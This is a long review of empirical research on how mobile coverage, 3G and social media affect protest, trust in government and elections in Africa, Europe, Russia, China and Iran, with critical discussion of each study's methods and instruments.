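Manacorda and Tesei divided Africa into 10,409 cells of about 55 by 55 kilometres and followed them from 1998 to 2012. During that period, the share of people with mobile coverage rose from 9% to 64%. Nearly all the coverage was 2G, which carries calls, texts and very basic internet access, so the study provides little evidence about social media.

Manacorda and Tesei counted protests with three datasets that draw largely on news reports. GDELT uses software to sort through articles, so it catches small protests but also records some events that were not protests and counts others twice. Researchers compile ACLED and SCAD by hand, and both contain far fewer events. Manacorda and Tesei also used the Afrobarometer surveys, which asked people in 27 countries whether they had joined a protest in the past year. About 12% said they had.

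Their main equation, leaving out the controls, is:

log(protests per head) = cell effect + country-year effect + β₁ × coverage + β₂ × coverage × growth

The cell effect removes lasting differences between places. The country-year effect removes anything that affects a whole country in a given year, including the recession itself. β₁ is the effect of coverage when national economic growth is zero, and β₂ measures how that effect changes with growth.

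When Manacorda and Tesei left out the interaction between mobile coverage and economic growth, coverage had no statistically significant effect on protest in any of the three datasets. When they included it, its coefficient (β₂) was negative in all three, meaning that the effect of coverage on protest was larger when growth was lower. In GDELT the coefficient was −5.776, so a fall of 4 percentage points in growth, a typical swing, raised protest by about 23% more in a fully covered cell than in an uncovered one (5.776 × 0.04 = 0.23).

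| Protest data | Yearly protests per 100,000 people | Extra rise in covered cells, using lightning | Extra rise, simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | 1.33 | 23% | 8% |
| ACLED | 0.09 | 9% | 2% (not significant) |
| SCAD | 0.06 | 8% | 2% |

These percentages are approximate because the researchers added one to the counts, as many cells had no protests. They also measure a change in the gap between covered and uncovered places, so covered places did not necessarily have more protest. Coverage starts to raise protest when growth falls below the rate at which β₁ + β₂ × growth equals zero, which is −8.5% in GDELT, −3.3% in SCAD and +2.9% in ACLED. β₁ is very imprecise, so these turning points are too. In a more flexible version, with separate estimates for fifty bands of growth, coverage raised protest significantly only in the worst years and made almost no difference in the best ones.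 Phones therefore probably increased protest in serious recessions, but it is unclear how serious a recession had to be.

African economies grew by about 5% a year on average in this period, which would explain why there was no average effect. But 60% of countries had at least one year of falling income, and a quarter had three or more.

Manacorda and Tesei illustrate the pattern with Senegal and Mali, where food prices rose by about 12% in 2008 and growth slowed by similar amounts. Senegal, with 74% mobile coverage, had food riots in both 2007 and 2008, while Mali, with 7%, had none. The example is weaker than it looks because the figure for Mali may be too low. Phone companies submit the coverage maps themselves, and one may have failed to send in its map. The maps still show less than 10% coverage in Mali in 2012, when the country had millions of mobile subscribers.

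### Is lightning a good instrument?

The estimates in the third column of the table rely on differences in lightning frequency, because lightning slowed the spread of networks. A strike near a tower can destroy its equipment by sending a surge through the cables. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Supplement to “Liberation Technology”*, put the cost of protection at about 15% of the cost of installing a tower. Where lightning was one standard deviation more frequent, coverage grew by about 0.25 percentage points less each year, or 3.75 points over the whole period.

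That is small compared with the 55-point growth in coverage across the continent. An instrument that has little effect on coverage gives unreliable estimates, and this one is only just strong enough. One of its two strength statistics, 6.97, is slightly below the stricter conventional threshold of 7.03. The instrument also affected coverage most in densely populated places, so the results may not apply to remote ones.

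The bigger question is whether lightning affects protest other than through phones. Economists have used rainfall as an instrument for so many things that it can hardly work through only one of them, and the title of the World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV* compares lightning with rainfall. Lightning also damages power lines, and *Electricity consumption*, by Mugyenyi, Gonzalez Sutil and Modi, uses it as an instrument for the reliability of Rwanda's power grid.

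Manacorda and Tesei found less protest in stormy places during recessions, which poor electricity could explain. Places with poor electricity may have fewer factories and offices, so they would lose fewer jobs in a national recession and have less reason to protest, whether or not they had phones. Anger over blackouts would not explain the finding, because it would lead to more protest in stormy places.

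The best evidence that stormy places were not simply less exposed to recessions is a placebo test. Manacorda and Tesei found no link between lightning and the response of protest to growth in GDELT's data from the 1990s, before phones spread. The link appeared in the early 2000s and strengthened as coverage expanded. A difference in exposure to recessions should have produced the link earlier, although GDELT recorded fewer protests then, which makes any link harder to detect. The results also had the same sign in months with almost no lightning, so storms were not just keeping people at home.

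In a less reassuring check, Manacorda and Tesei allowed the effect of growth to vary with each cell's population, night-time light (a measure of economic activity), rainfall and temperature. This comes closest to testing whether stormy places respond differently to recessions for reasons other than phones. The estimates stayed negative and roughly doubled in size, but only the one from SCAD data remained statistically significant. Together, the tests make it likely that phones increased protest in recessions, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The simple comparison, which does not use lightning, gives effects about a third to a fifth as large.

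All of these figures come from news reports, so reporting bias could inflate them, but the Afrobarometer surveys do not depend on journalists. In those surveys, the same fall in growth added about three percentage points to the gap in protest participation between places where everyone used a phone and places where nobody did. The surveys cover too few places and years to use lightning in this comparison.

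### How phones and hard times combine

Manacorda and Tesei explain the pattern with a model of people in a network. In bad times, people have less work to lose by protesting and more to complain about. Each person is more willing to protest if others will, but has to guess whether they will. A phone gives a person more contacts, and everyone knows roughly how connected the population is.

In a simplified version, a person's chance of protesting is a − b × growth, plus c times the share of others expected to protest. If people guess correctly, the share who protest, y, is:

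y = (a − b × growth) / (1 − c)

Here a is the willingness to protest when growth is zero, b is how strongly people react to the economy, and c is how strongly they react to one another. Suppose b is 0.25 and growth falls by 4 points. Each person's chance of protesting rises by one point before anyone considers what others will do. If c is 0.5, participation ends up two points higher, because people are more likely to protest when they expect others to. Now suppose phones raise b to 0.5, because people learn more about the recession, and c to 0.75, because they can coordinate. The same recession then raises participation by eight points (2 / (1 − 0.75)). Phones make little difference in good times, when there is no recession to react to.

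Manacorda and Tesei estimated these responses from the Afrobarometer surveys. When participation by others rose by 10 percentage points, a person without a phone became about 6.5 points more likely to protest, which corresponds to a c of about 0.65. People with phones responded by roughly 3.6 points more, though this difference was not statistically significant. Their total response slightly exceeds 10 points, which would put c above 1. If everyone had a phone, each new protester would then bring out more than one other, and the model would have no stable level of protest. The estimate for phone users is therefore probably too high.

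It also rests on the strong assumption that living among phone users affects a person's decision to protest only through how many of them protest. And people are not always more likely to protest when they expect others to. Davide Cantoni and colleagues, whom Manacorda and Tesei cite, found that potential protesters in Hong Kong were less likely to turn out when they expected more people to do so.

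Manacorda and Tesei attribute about 58% of the effect of phones on protest to information and 42% to coordination. This split is a rough guess because it comes from the same imprecise estimates. The evidence that information matters is better. In a downturn, phone users were no more likely than others to be out of work, but they were more likely to distrust the president and to think the national economy had become much worse. The result about the economy weakened when the researchers controlled for education and other characteristics.

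The news that phones carry may come from far away. *The political consequences of Africa's mobile revolution* (2025) finds that coverage lowered rural people's trust in government because relatives in the cities told them how hard life was there. This fits Manacorda and Tesei's finding that the effect of phones on protest depended much more on the state of the national economy than on the local one, which people can observe without a phone.

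### Autocracies and captured media

Phones should matter more where people cannot vote a government out or read about its failures in the newspapers. Manacorda and Tesei tested this by splitting their sample by democracy and media capture. They classed countries as democratic if they scored at least 5 on the Polity index, which rates political systems, and the media as captured if press freedom was below the world median.

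In GDELT, a 4-point fall in growth widened the gap in protest between cells with and without mobile coverage by 28% in non-democracies and 12% in democracies. In SCAD, the figures were 6% and close to zero. Of these four estimates, only SCAD's for non-democracies was statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for countries with captured media, where the effects were significant in both datasets, at 24% in GDELT and 8% in SCAD. Neither dataset showed a significant effect where the press was free. In ACLED, however, the estimate was larger for countries with a free press, though it was not significant. The paper does not test whether the differences between the groups are significant.

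*Voicing Discontent*, which uses two country-level datasets and one covering smaller areas, also finds that mobile phones increase protest and argues that the effect is larger in authoritarian regimes. These results may not apply to every autocracy. Manacorda and Tesei warn that most of the countries they studied were poor and had weak states, and that more technologically advanced autocracies may be different.

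### A larger average effect worldwide

In their worldwide comparison, Christensen and Garfias found that gaining mobile coverage raised the chance of a protest by more than half its average level, even without a recession. Manacorda and Tesei's use of lightning does not explain the disagreement between the two studies, because they also found average effects near zero when they simply compared the same grid cells over time.

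Christensen and Garfias may have found a large average effect because of the period they studied. Their data begin just before the global financial crisis and include the Arab uprisings of 2011, so people in many of their countries had new reasons to protest. If phones mobilise people only when they have grievances, the average effect should be large in such a period. Christensen and Garfias also measured whether a place had any protest, while Manacorda and Tesei counted protests per head. Christensen and Garfias's result may also partly reflect companies building towers where unrest was already growing. Neither study tested which explanation is right.

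Christensen and Garfias suggest that phones might also encourage protest by spreading news of repression. A government that expects a large and angry audience may hold back, which makes protesting safer. Governments can also try to stop the news from spreading. In Mozambique, people used text messages to call for protests against the rising cost of living, and phone recordings of the police response drew attention abroad. The government suspended text messaging.

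### From protest to loss of power

Manacorda and Tesei's design could not measure whether phones helped to remove any government, because its country-year effects absorb national events such as the fall of a president.

At GDELT's average rate, a 23% increase is only about one more protest a year for every 330,000 people. But the size and location of protests matter more than their number, and the effects were larger in densely populated areas, where protests are more likely to threaten a government.

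Fourteen African countries had food riots between 2007 and 2012. Mass protests drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, but the presidents of Algeria, Cameroon and Uganda and the king of Morocco were still in power at the end of 2012. Manacorda and Tesei contrast Senegal with its neighbour Mali, which had no food riots, but both countries changed leaders. Senegal's president lost an election in March 2012, and soldiers overthrew Mali's president the same month, mainly because the army was angry about a rebellion in the north.

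Most rulers let phone networks grow, so they evidently did not regard phones as an unacceptable danger. In *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, Manacorda and Tesei attribute this to the economic, and possibly political, gains that governments expected. If phones raise incomes, they may also prevent some of the hardship that leads to protest. Rulers can interrupt service when they expect a protest. Angola did so for the first time in July 2025, for at least three hours, before planned protests over fuel prices, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn 2025 Internet Shutdowns Report*.

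Newer studies of 3G come closer to measuring whether it threatens those in power. *Mobile Internet access and political outcomes* (Donati 2023) found that the arrival of 3G in South Africa increased protests, raised turnout in the 2016 municipal elections by two percentage points and cut the ruling party's vote share by three. Those elections did not decide the national government, which the African National Congress continued to control.

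Malawi's government lost power. In *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies*, Yeandle compared polling stations that gained 3G between the 2014 and 2019 elections with other stations. The ruling party's vote share and the share of rejected ballots both fell in the newly covered places. In interviews and focus groups, people said opposition parties had used social media to campaign and organise.

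President Peter Mutharika still won the official count in 2019. After months of protest, judges annulled the result in 2020, and he lost the rerun to an opposition alliance. Mobile internet may have contributed to his defeat by reducing his vote and making the protests easier to organise. But Yeandle's estimates cover only the 2019 vote, and the judges and the alliance were probably more important. Yeandle also notes that Malawi was at an early stage of internet adoption, before its rulers had developed a response. In September 2025, after high inflation and fuel shortages, Mutharika defeated the president who had replaced him.

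## Mobile internet and support for governments in office

A few thousand people can stage a protest, but a government that holds elections also depends on the opinions of people who never protest. Most of the evidence that phones changed those opinions concerns third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which let people browse the web and watch videos on a phone. Mobile broadband subscriptions rose from 4 per 100 people worldwide in 2007 to 70 in 2018.

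### Confidence in government as 3G spread

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2020), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya matched maps of 3G coverage to Gallup World Poll interviews with 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Respondents said whether they had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether they thought corruption was widespread in the government. The poll reached about 65 people per region in a typical year, too few to say much about any one region but enough to compare thousands of them.

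The main equation, leaving out the controls, is:

confidence = region effect + year effect + γ × 3G coverage

Coverage is the share of a region's people who live where there is a 3G signal. For confidence in the national government, γ is −0.063, which means that going from no coverage to full coverage lowers confidence by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage rose by 39 points in the average region, so 3G reduced confidence by about 2.5 points (0.063 × 39), from an average of 51%. Among rural people, confidence fell by 3.5 points. The share of people who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77%. An index that combines all four answers fell by 2.2 points, about as much as it falls when national unemployment rises by 2.2 points.

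These changes are modest, partly because many people with a signal had no smartphone. Guriev and colleagues calculate that mobile internet persuaded at most 17.6% of the people it reached to stop approving of their government. The true share is lower if some people heard the news from someone else's phone.

Companies might have built 3G networks in regions where people were already losing confidence in government. Guriev and colleagues checked for this and found that next year's coverage was not related to this year's confidence. They also examined 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a single year. The index showed no trend before the jump and was about 3.6 points lower afterwards, with no sign of recovery three years later. But only 219 of these regions had surveys from both before and after the jump.

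Mobile internet coverage did not affect how satisfied people were with their lives, so the internet was not simply making them gloomier. Nor did it affect confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves. Older 2G networks, if they had any effect, raised approval of governments. This need not conflict with Manacorda and Tesei's finding that 2G increased protest during African recessions, because a small minority organises most protests. It is harder to reconcile with *Mobile technology and political behaviour in Africa*, which links basic phones to a loss of political trust among rural Africans. The worldwide average may hide a different pattern in rural Africa.

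The main estimate draws partly on differences between countries. When Guriev and colleagues compared only regions of the same country in the same year, the effect was smaller but still statistically significant for five of their six measures. This comparison is less likely to be distorted by national events, such as a recession that coincided with the arrival of 3G, but it misses the effect of scandals that began online and then reached everyone in the country.

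They also used lightning, as Manacorda and Tesei had done. This gave a γ of −0.329 for the index in the poorer half of countries, compared with −0.120 from the simpler method. Taken literally, the larger figure means that mobile internet persuaded 115% of the people it reached, which is possible only if phones also informed people who did not own one. That certainly happens to some extent, but the lightning estimate is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

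### Censorship and corruption

Guriev and colleagues then divided countries by censorship, using scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. The table shows the change in the index that their estimates imply for the average 39-point rise in coverage.

| Media in the country | Effect of 3G on the approval index |
|---|---|
| Uncensored internet, freer press | −1.8 points |
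| Uncensored internet, controlled press | −4.2 points |
| Censored internet, controlled press | About zero |

The table has no row for countries that censored the internet but not the press, because the sample had none. 3G reduced approval of the government most where newspapers and television repeated the government's view and people could find other views only online. Where governments censored both the press and the internet, 3G still brought more homes online, but approval did not fall. This suggests that the effect comes from what people read and watch online rather than from having a connection.

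Governments may censor the internet because they are already unpopular. Guriev and colleagues show that this would make the difference between censored and uncensored countries look smaller than it is, and they got similar results when they kept each country's classification fixed. A harder problem is that governments able to filter the internet may differ in other ways. Guriev and colleagues found no link between online censorship and the education of a country's leaders, but education is a rough measure of a government's skill. People in censored countries may also be more afraid to tell an interviewer that they have lost confidence in the government, which would partly explain the absence of any effect there.

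Censored internet may even have helped some governments. The estimates imply that confidence in the honesty of elections rose by about two points where governments censored the internet. Confidence rose little or not at all on the other three questions, so this gain may be due to chance.

Filtering the internet takes technical skill, and few governments did it in these years. A weak state may control the national broadcaster and intimidate newspaper editors but be unable to filter what people see on their phones. Such a state belongs in the second row of the table, where governments lost the most approval.

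The effect of 3G on approval also depended on corruption. Guriev and colleagues ranked 104 countries by how much attention the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, gave to corruption in its country reports, and divided them into 13 groups of eight. In the least corrupt group (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), 3G raised approval. The result holds when the next five countries are added, but also adding the United States, which ranks fourteenth, reduces the effect to zero. A likely explanation is that people in clean countries read about scandals elsewhere and thought better of their own officials. According to FREE Policy Briefs, 3G had this positive effect in about 10% of countries.

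The internet also seems to have spread news of real corruption. When reports of corruption in a country rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought the government was clean fell by 2.9 points in regions with full 3G coverage and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points in regions with none. The response was much stronger in countries where corruption was less common, since people who already expect officials to steal learn little from one more case. In the more corrupt half of countries, 3G made people think worse of the government even when the reports showed no new corruption. Guriev and colleagues suggest that people there were learning about cases missing from the reports.

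### Later networks

The coverage maps treat any place with 4G as also having 3G, so the estimates cannot separate the effect of 4G from that of 3G. The combined effect stayed about the same size throughout the period, even as 4G spread in the later years.

The data end in 2017, and governments have had time to adapt since. Talgatova's (2026) review of research on censorship and propaganda, *Information Control in Autocracies*, points to newer tools such as algorithmic content moderation and artificially generated images, sound and video. A government that could not filter the internet in 2015 may be able to now, which would move it from the second row of the table to the third.

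### Votes in European democracies

Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018 to find out whether governments lost votes because of lower confidence in them. They compared 398 districts as mobile internet coverage in the average district rose from 37% to 90% of the population.

| Party | Average vote share | Estimated effect of 3G |
|---|---|---|
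| Ruling party | 30% | −4.7 points |
| Right-wing populists | 13.6% | +4.6 points |
| Left-wing populists | 6.5% | +3.6 points |
| All populists | 26% | +6.1 points |
| Greens | 3.9% | About zero |
| Non-populist opposition | 43% | −1.6 points (not significant) |

Populist parties claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. The totals for left and right do not add up to the figure for all populists because some populist parties fit neither group. Those parties lost votes, though the loss was not statistically significant. The estimate for the non-populist opposition is imprecise, with a 95% range from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about four, so these parties may have gained a little. The estimate for the Greens is much more precise.

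Populist parties also lost votes when they were in government. The arrival of 3G therefore seems to have hurt whoever held office, and did not give populists a lasting advantage.

The voting results are less secure than the survey results. Lightning does not predict the spread of 3G in Europe, so Guriev and colleagues could not use it as an instrument. Their equation controls for events that affected all of Europe in a given year and for changes in things such as unemployment and income, but not for other events in a single country. Populist parties grew in these years because of the debt crisis and the arrival of refugees, and Guriev and colleagues accept that the spread of 3G may partly have coincided with a time when voters were turning to populists anyway. The survey data show almost no average effect on approval in Europe, with a clear fall only among rural people, so a loss of 4.7 points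 for governments is surprisingly large. Turnout fell by about two points, which explains part of the loss, but the ruling party also lost votes as a share of all registered voters.

These results do not apply directly to weak states. European officials generally count votes honestly, and losing governments leave office. European populists could form a party, reach voters through Facebook and win seats under proportional rules, while the main challenger in a weak state may be an army faction or a rebel group that does not stand for election. The survey results are a better guide to weak states, because the fall in approval was statistically significant in Africa and the Americas and did not depend on how democratic a country was.

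### Votes and approval in single countries

Donati estimates that 3G reduced support for South Africa's ruling party by three points in 2016, based on comparing places over time as the network reached them. In an earlier version, Donati put the loss at almost seven points. Both estimates match the European result in direction, but the size depends on choices in the analysis. Turnout rose in South Africa and fell in Europe, so the two studies give conflicting evidence on whether mobile internet draws people into politics.

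Malaysia is a closer test of managed elections. The same coalition, Barisan Nasional, had governed since independence in 1957, helped by its control of the press and of electoral boundaries. In the 2008 election it lost the two-thirds majority that had let it amend the constitution. *The unintended consequences of internet diffusion* (Miner 2015) measured how fast internet use had grown in each area since 2004 by matching the addresses of connected computers to physical locations. Most Malaysians did not yet have mobile broadband, so the study is evidence about the internet in general.

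The areas that got the internet first may have been turning against the coalition anyway, so Miner used distance to the main network cables as an instrumental variable. Areas far from the cables are more expensive to connect. This instrument is doubtful if the cables follow roads and cities. Miner attributes 6.6 points of the swing against the coalition to the internet, nearly half of the total. In a draft, Miner (2011) attributed a third of an 11-point swing to it, or a little under four points, and found that it raised turnout, but the published version found no effect on turnout.

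Russia's government allowed a mostly open internet for years while it controlled television. Rosenberg and Tarnikova (2022) analysed 17,824 survey responses from 64 Russian regions between 2010 and 2019. People who used the internet more approved of the government less, but people who used VKontakte, a Russian social network, approved of it more. These are correlations between individuals, and they may arise because people who dislike the government prefer foreign platforms. Still, they suggest that support for a government depends on which platforms people use as well as on how much they use the internet. A government that can influence a popular domestic network may gain support through phones that also expose it to criticism on other platforms.

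Phones can also affect the vote count. Gonzalez found less fraud at Afghan polling centres with mobile coverage, and Yeandle found fewer irregularities in the parts of Malawi that 3G had reached. An incumbent who relies on fraud could therefore find it harder to add fake votes while winning fewer real ones. But challengers stuff ballot boxes too in areas they control, so less fraud does not always mean fewer votes for the government.

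### Losing votes without losing office

In March 2017 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny released a film on YouTube about the wealth of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev. State-controlled television ignored it. Within a month Medvedev's approval had fallen by ten points, which had never happened before, and Guriev and colleagues found no other news that could explain it. According to a survey two weeks after the release, almost 10% of Russians who had never used the internet had seen or heard about the film. Medvedev remained prime minister until January 2020, when President Vladimir Putin replaced him with another loyal official. Navalny went to prison in 2021 and died there in 2024.

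According to Guriev, Russia's autocratic system kept discontent from turning into electoral gains for the opposition (Moscow Times, 2020). In Romania, where elections were competitive, a candidate who campaigned against corruption on Facebook defeated the sitting prime minister by almost nine points in the 2014 presidential election.

Malaysia is an intermediate case. If Miner's estimate is right, the ruling coalition would probably have kept its two-thirds majority in 2008 without the internet, but it stayed in power anyway. In 2013 it won only about 47% of the vote but 60% of the seats, because the rural districts that supported it had far fewer voters than urban ones. While the coalition was still in power, openDemocracy cited Malaysia as a country where the internet enabled protest without truly threatening an authoritarian system.

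Voters removed the coalition in 2018, ten years after the swing that Miner studied. Cheong's *Making (internet) space for the ‘opposition playground’ in Malaysia* traces the opposition's gains to the late 1990s, when activists began using the internet to get around the controlled press. Other causes were at least as important in the defeat. Investigators had linked the prime minister, Najib Razak, to the theft of billions of dollars from a state investment fund, and a former prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had left the ruling party to lead the opposition. No study has isolated the internet's effect on the 2018 result, and comparisons between districts could not show whether the internet encouraged Mahathir to defect.

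Mobile internet also led people to doubt that elections were honest. In the worldwide survey, 3G reduced confidence in elections by about three points, more than it reduced confidence in the government. Voters who think the result is fixed may stay at home, which helps an incumbent whose supporters still turn out. They may also refuse to accept the result, as Malawians did in 2019, but there judges were willing to annul it. In Afghanistan's 2009 presidential election, auditors threw out enough fraudulent votes to push Hamid Karzai below the 50% he needed to win outright. His opponent withdrew from the runoff, saying it would be no fairer than the first round, and Karzai kept the presidency for another five years.

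## Social media in Russia, China and Iran

Few African governments could filter the internet when protests were spreading through mobile phones. Russia, China and Iran are stronger states, with large security services and experienced censors. Each faced protests that people organised or publicised on social media, and each had time to respond.

### Russia: VK and the 2011 protests

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), a social network much like Facebook, in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. At first he admitted only people who applied through a student forum, and he approved each account himself. These students drew in friends and relatives from their home towns. VK opened to the public a month later. By August 2011 it had 23 million daily visitors in Russia, more than twice as many as Facebook.

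In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) used this history as an instrumental variable. They counted the students from each of 625 cities who had attended the university at about the same time as Durov. Cities that sent more students in those years adopted VK earlier and still had more users in 2011. Such cities may also have been richer or better educated, so the researchers controlled for the number of students each sent a few years earlier and later. The numbers were small, almost always below 40 per city, so much of the remaining variation was probably chance.

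Fraud inflated the vote for the ruling party, United Russia, in the parliamentary election of 4 December 2011. One exit poll gave the party 23.6% in Moscow, about 20 points below the official result. Most traditional media ignored the fraud, but reports and videos of it spread online. The following weekend, people protested in about 13% of the cities in a sample that excluded Moscow and St Petersburg.

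| Outcome | Effect of 10% more VK users, 2020 | The same, corrected in 2023 | Simple comparison of cities, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a protest | +4.6 points | +4.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Number of protesters | +19% | +18% | +3% |
| United Russia's vote, 2011 | +2.6 points | +1.9 points | −0.4 points |
| Vladimir Putin's vote, 2012 | +1.5 points | +1.0 points | −0.2 points |

By the 2020 estimate, 1,000 extra VK users in an average city brought out about 50 more protesters.

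*Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) corrects the coordinates of 58 cities. The errors had distorted two of the original paper's controls, each city's distance from Moscow and from St Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the instrument almost stopped predicting VK use. Its strength statistic fell from 11 to 0.7, and the usual minimum is 10. The researchers attribute this to the near-perfect correlation between the two distances and prefer driving distances, which raise the statistic to 14.

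This explanation is not fully convincing, because two nearly identical controls can weaken the estimate for a third variable only if the small difference between them matters, and here it seems to have mattered. Cities that were closer to St Petersburg relative to Moscow had more VK users, so the number of Durov's fellow students may partly stand in for closeness to St Petersburg. After the correction, cities that sent more students in Durov's years were still more likely to protest, and students from earlier or later years made no significant difference, but it is less certain that VK was the reason.

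The evidence that VK increased support for the government is weaker. In 2020 Enikolopov and colleagues concluded that VK had raised the vote for pro-government candidates in four of the five national elections they studied. In the corrected results these gains are smaller and of borderline statistical significance. Their original analysis of a survey taken weeks before the 2011 election also found that fewer people were ready to protest where VK was more popular, but that result is no longer significant after the correction.

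If VK did not turn people against the government, it must have increased protest mainly by helping already discontented people coordinate, as in Little's model. Two other results support this. VK had a larger effect in bigger cities, where a crowd is harder to organise. Among larger cities, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, so the split should have mattered only if people needed to be on the same network to organise.

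### How the Russian government adapted

During the protests the FSB, Russia's main security service, asked Durov to block opposition groups, some of which had more than 30,000 subscribers. He refused, arguing that users would leave for foreign competitors such as Facebook. The movement declined despite his refusal. On 6 May 2012, the day before Putin's inauguration, a Moscow rally ended in clashes with the police. Prosecutors charged more than 30 activists, and many went to prison for years.

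The government began to censor social media in 2012. In 2014, Durov had to sell his shares in VK, and he lost his job as chief executive after refusing to block groups of Ukrainian revolutionaries. Companies linked to the state-controlled gas producer Gazprom took over VK in late 2021. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram, which made it harder for users to reach the competitors Durov had expected them to choose. Putin won another term in March 2024 without a serious opponent.

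A study of VK in 2011 measures the effect of a network whose owner could still refuse the security services. By 2022 many Russians were using VK under owners close to the state, and its effect on protest could be quite different.

### China: posts that spread protest and warn officials

China blocked Twitter and Facebook in 2009, and that August the company Sina launched Weibo, a similar service under Chinese control. Weibo had over 500 million registered users by the end of 2012. The government censored it heavily but left up a surprising number of posts. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found about 4 million posts about protests or strikes among 13.2 billion from 2009 to 2013. Many criticised the government and sympathised with the protesters. Chinese newspapers and television carried very little of this.

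They then tested whether Weibo spread protests from one city to another. They measured how closely Weibo connected two cities by counting how often people in one reposted messages from the other on subjects unrelated to protests. Cities with close ties on Weibo often have similar industries, so falling wages could cause strikes in both even without Weibo. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly protests had spread between the same cities before Weibo existed, and attributed only the additional spread to Weibo.

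Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of a protest in another city within two days by 34% of its average level. For strikes, the increase was 21%. Protests mostly inspired others about the same issue, but some spread to other issues, for example from corruption to the environment. The largest wave of protests just before Weibo's launch affected cities with about 4% of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that by 2013 the largest wave would have affected cities with 6% of the population without Weibo, and nearly 15% with it.

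The researchers' protest data come from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster outside mainland China. The broadcaster may have heard about more protests once people could post about them, but the researchers say their results hold when they account for this reporting bias.

Censors had removed most posts about where and when to meet, so these protests did not spread the way Little's model describes. The remaining posts described grievances and expressed anger. They may have spread the protests by showing that people elsewhere were protesting without severe punishment, or by making readers angry too.

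An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Why does China allow freer social media?* (2017), used the same 13.2 billion posts to show how useful Weibo was to the government. Posts about protests and strikes helped predict specific events. Even more posts accused officials of corruption, and these accusations predicted which individuals would later face charges. This information matters to leaders in Beijing, who depend on local officials to govern and cannot rely on them to report their own misconduct. The government also used Weibo for propaganda, and Strömberg (2020) cites an estimate that it had twice as many accounts there as it admitted.

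These findings are compatible because workers and police can read the same posts. Suppose that without Weibo, there would be protests in four cities, all of which would surprise the police. With Weibo, there are protests in six cities, but the police learn of four of them in advance from posts. Protests have increased by half, while surprise protests have fallen from four to two. Counting all protests would suggest that Weibo helped challengers, while counting only the surprises would suggest that it helped the government. The 2017 paper does not settle which effect was larger, because it shows what officials could have learned from the posts but not how often they acted on them.

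China's government also tolerates many small protests because they reveal local problems and rarely target national leaders. Qin and colleagues argue that leaving posts online gives the government information but also spreads protest, even after censors remove instructions for organising.

The Chinese government tightened its control of the media after 2013. Since 2015, Freedom House has ranked China as the country with the least internet freedom. The posts in these studies end in 2013 and the protest data in 2017, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains, though it has not disappeared entirely. In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi, people in many cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, and videos of the protests spread online faster than censors could delete them. The government dropped most of the restrictions the next month, and the Communist Party stayed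 in power.

### Iran: supporters who flooded the debate

Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died in September 2022 after Iran's morality police arrested her for allegedly breaking headscarf rules. Protests spread across the country within days. Iran had blocked Twitter, but many people reached it through software that disguises their location and posted more than 200 million tweets with the Persian hashtag #MahsaAmini in two months.

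Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, studied how the government's supporters responded. They collected 78,088 tweets that had received more than 1,000 likes in a day, then read through the accounts that posted them and identified 1,388 accounts that supported the regime. These accounts posted 6,170 of the tweets, or about 8%.

Most of the accounts probably belonged to real people, and only 4% used fake identities, though the researchers had expected to find many bots (automated accounts) and fake users. About 40% of the supporters' tactics involved insults, such as calling female protesters prostitutes. False information and conspiracy theories made up about 8% each. The supporters also praised Iran's leader, boasted about the country's missiles, and posted about everyday life as if nothing were happening.

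There is less evidence that they weakened the movement from within. The researchers classed 18% of the accounts as suspicious, meaning they seemed to be trying to infiltrate the opposition, and these sent about 10% of the tweets. Of the tactics the researchers coded, 58% aimed to change the subject, 26% to discredit activists, and only 2.6% to stir up conflict among the government's opponents.

The true share could be higher, because a skilled infiltrator looks like an ordinary opponent of the regime. The study also covers only popular tweets, so it would miss bots that mainly repost other people's messages or send abusive replies. The researchers judged that 84% of the accounts were probably not part of a coordinated campaign, but they also found ordinary users copying tweets from prominent ones and thought the activity as a whole was probably organised. They did not measure whether any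 of it made people less likely to protest.

### Bots and ties between activists

A separate study suggests that bots could weaken a movement without persuading anyone. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, followed Twitter users at the core of the American Black Lives Matter protests, from their peak on 7–8 June 2020 to early September. For 3,291 people, they measured how many of each person's human contacts were also connected to one another, using the formula:

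C = 2e / (k(k − 1))

Here k is the number of contacts and e is the number of connections between them. If someone has five contacts and four pairs of them repost each other, C is 8/20, or 0.4. If two of those pairs stop reposting each other, C falls to 0.2, even though the person still has five contacts.

C fell more by September for people whose contacts had more links with bots in June. The same pattern held in 657 small communities, and at both levels the drop was concentrated among people who supported the movement. The researchers suggest that bots add noise that makes talking to other people less rewarding, and they warn that generative AI makes convincing bots cheap to produce.

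The title claims more than the data can show. Bots may gather around the most excited parts of a protest network, where ties form quickly and would fade without them. The researchers also classified 55% of the core users as bots, but some may have been people who repost constantly, in which case the result is partly about them. The study did not establish who ran the bots, so it is not evidence that a government used them to break up a movement. It identifies a tactic that Iran or another government could use, but Kermani and colleagues found few signs of bots among the popular accounts that supported Iran's regime.

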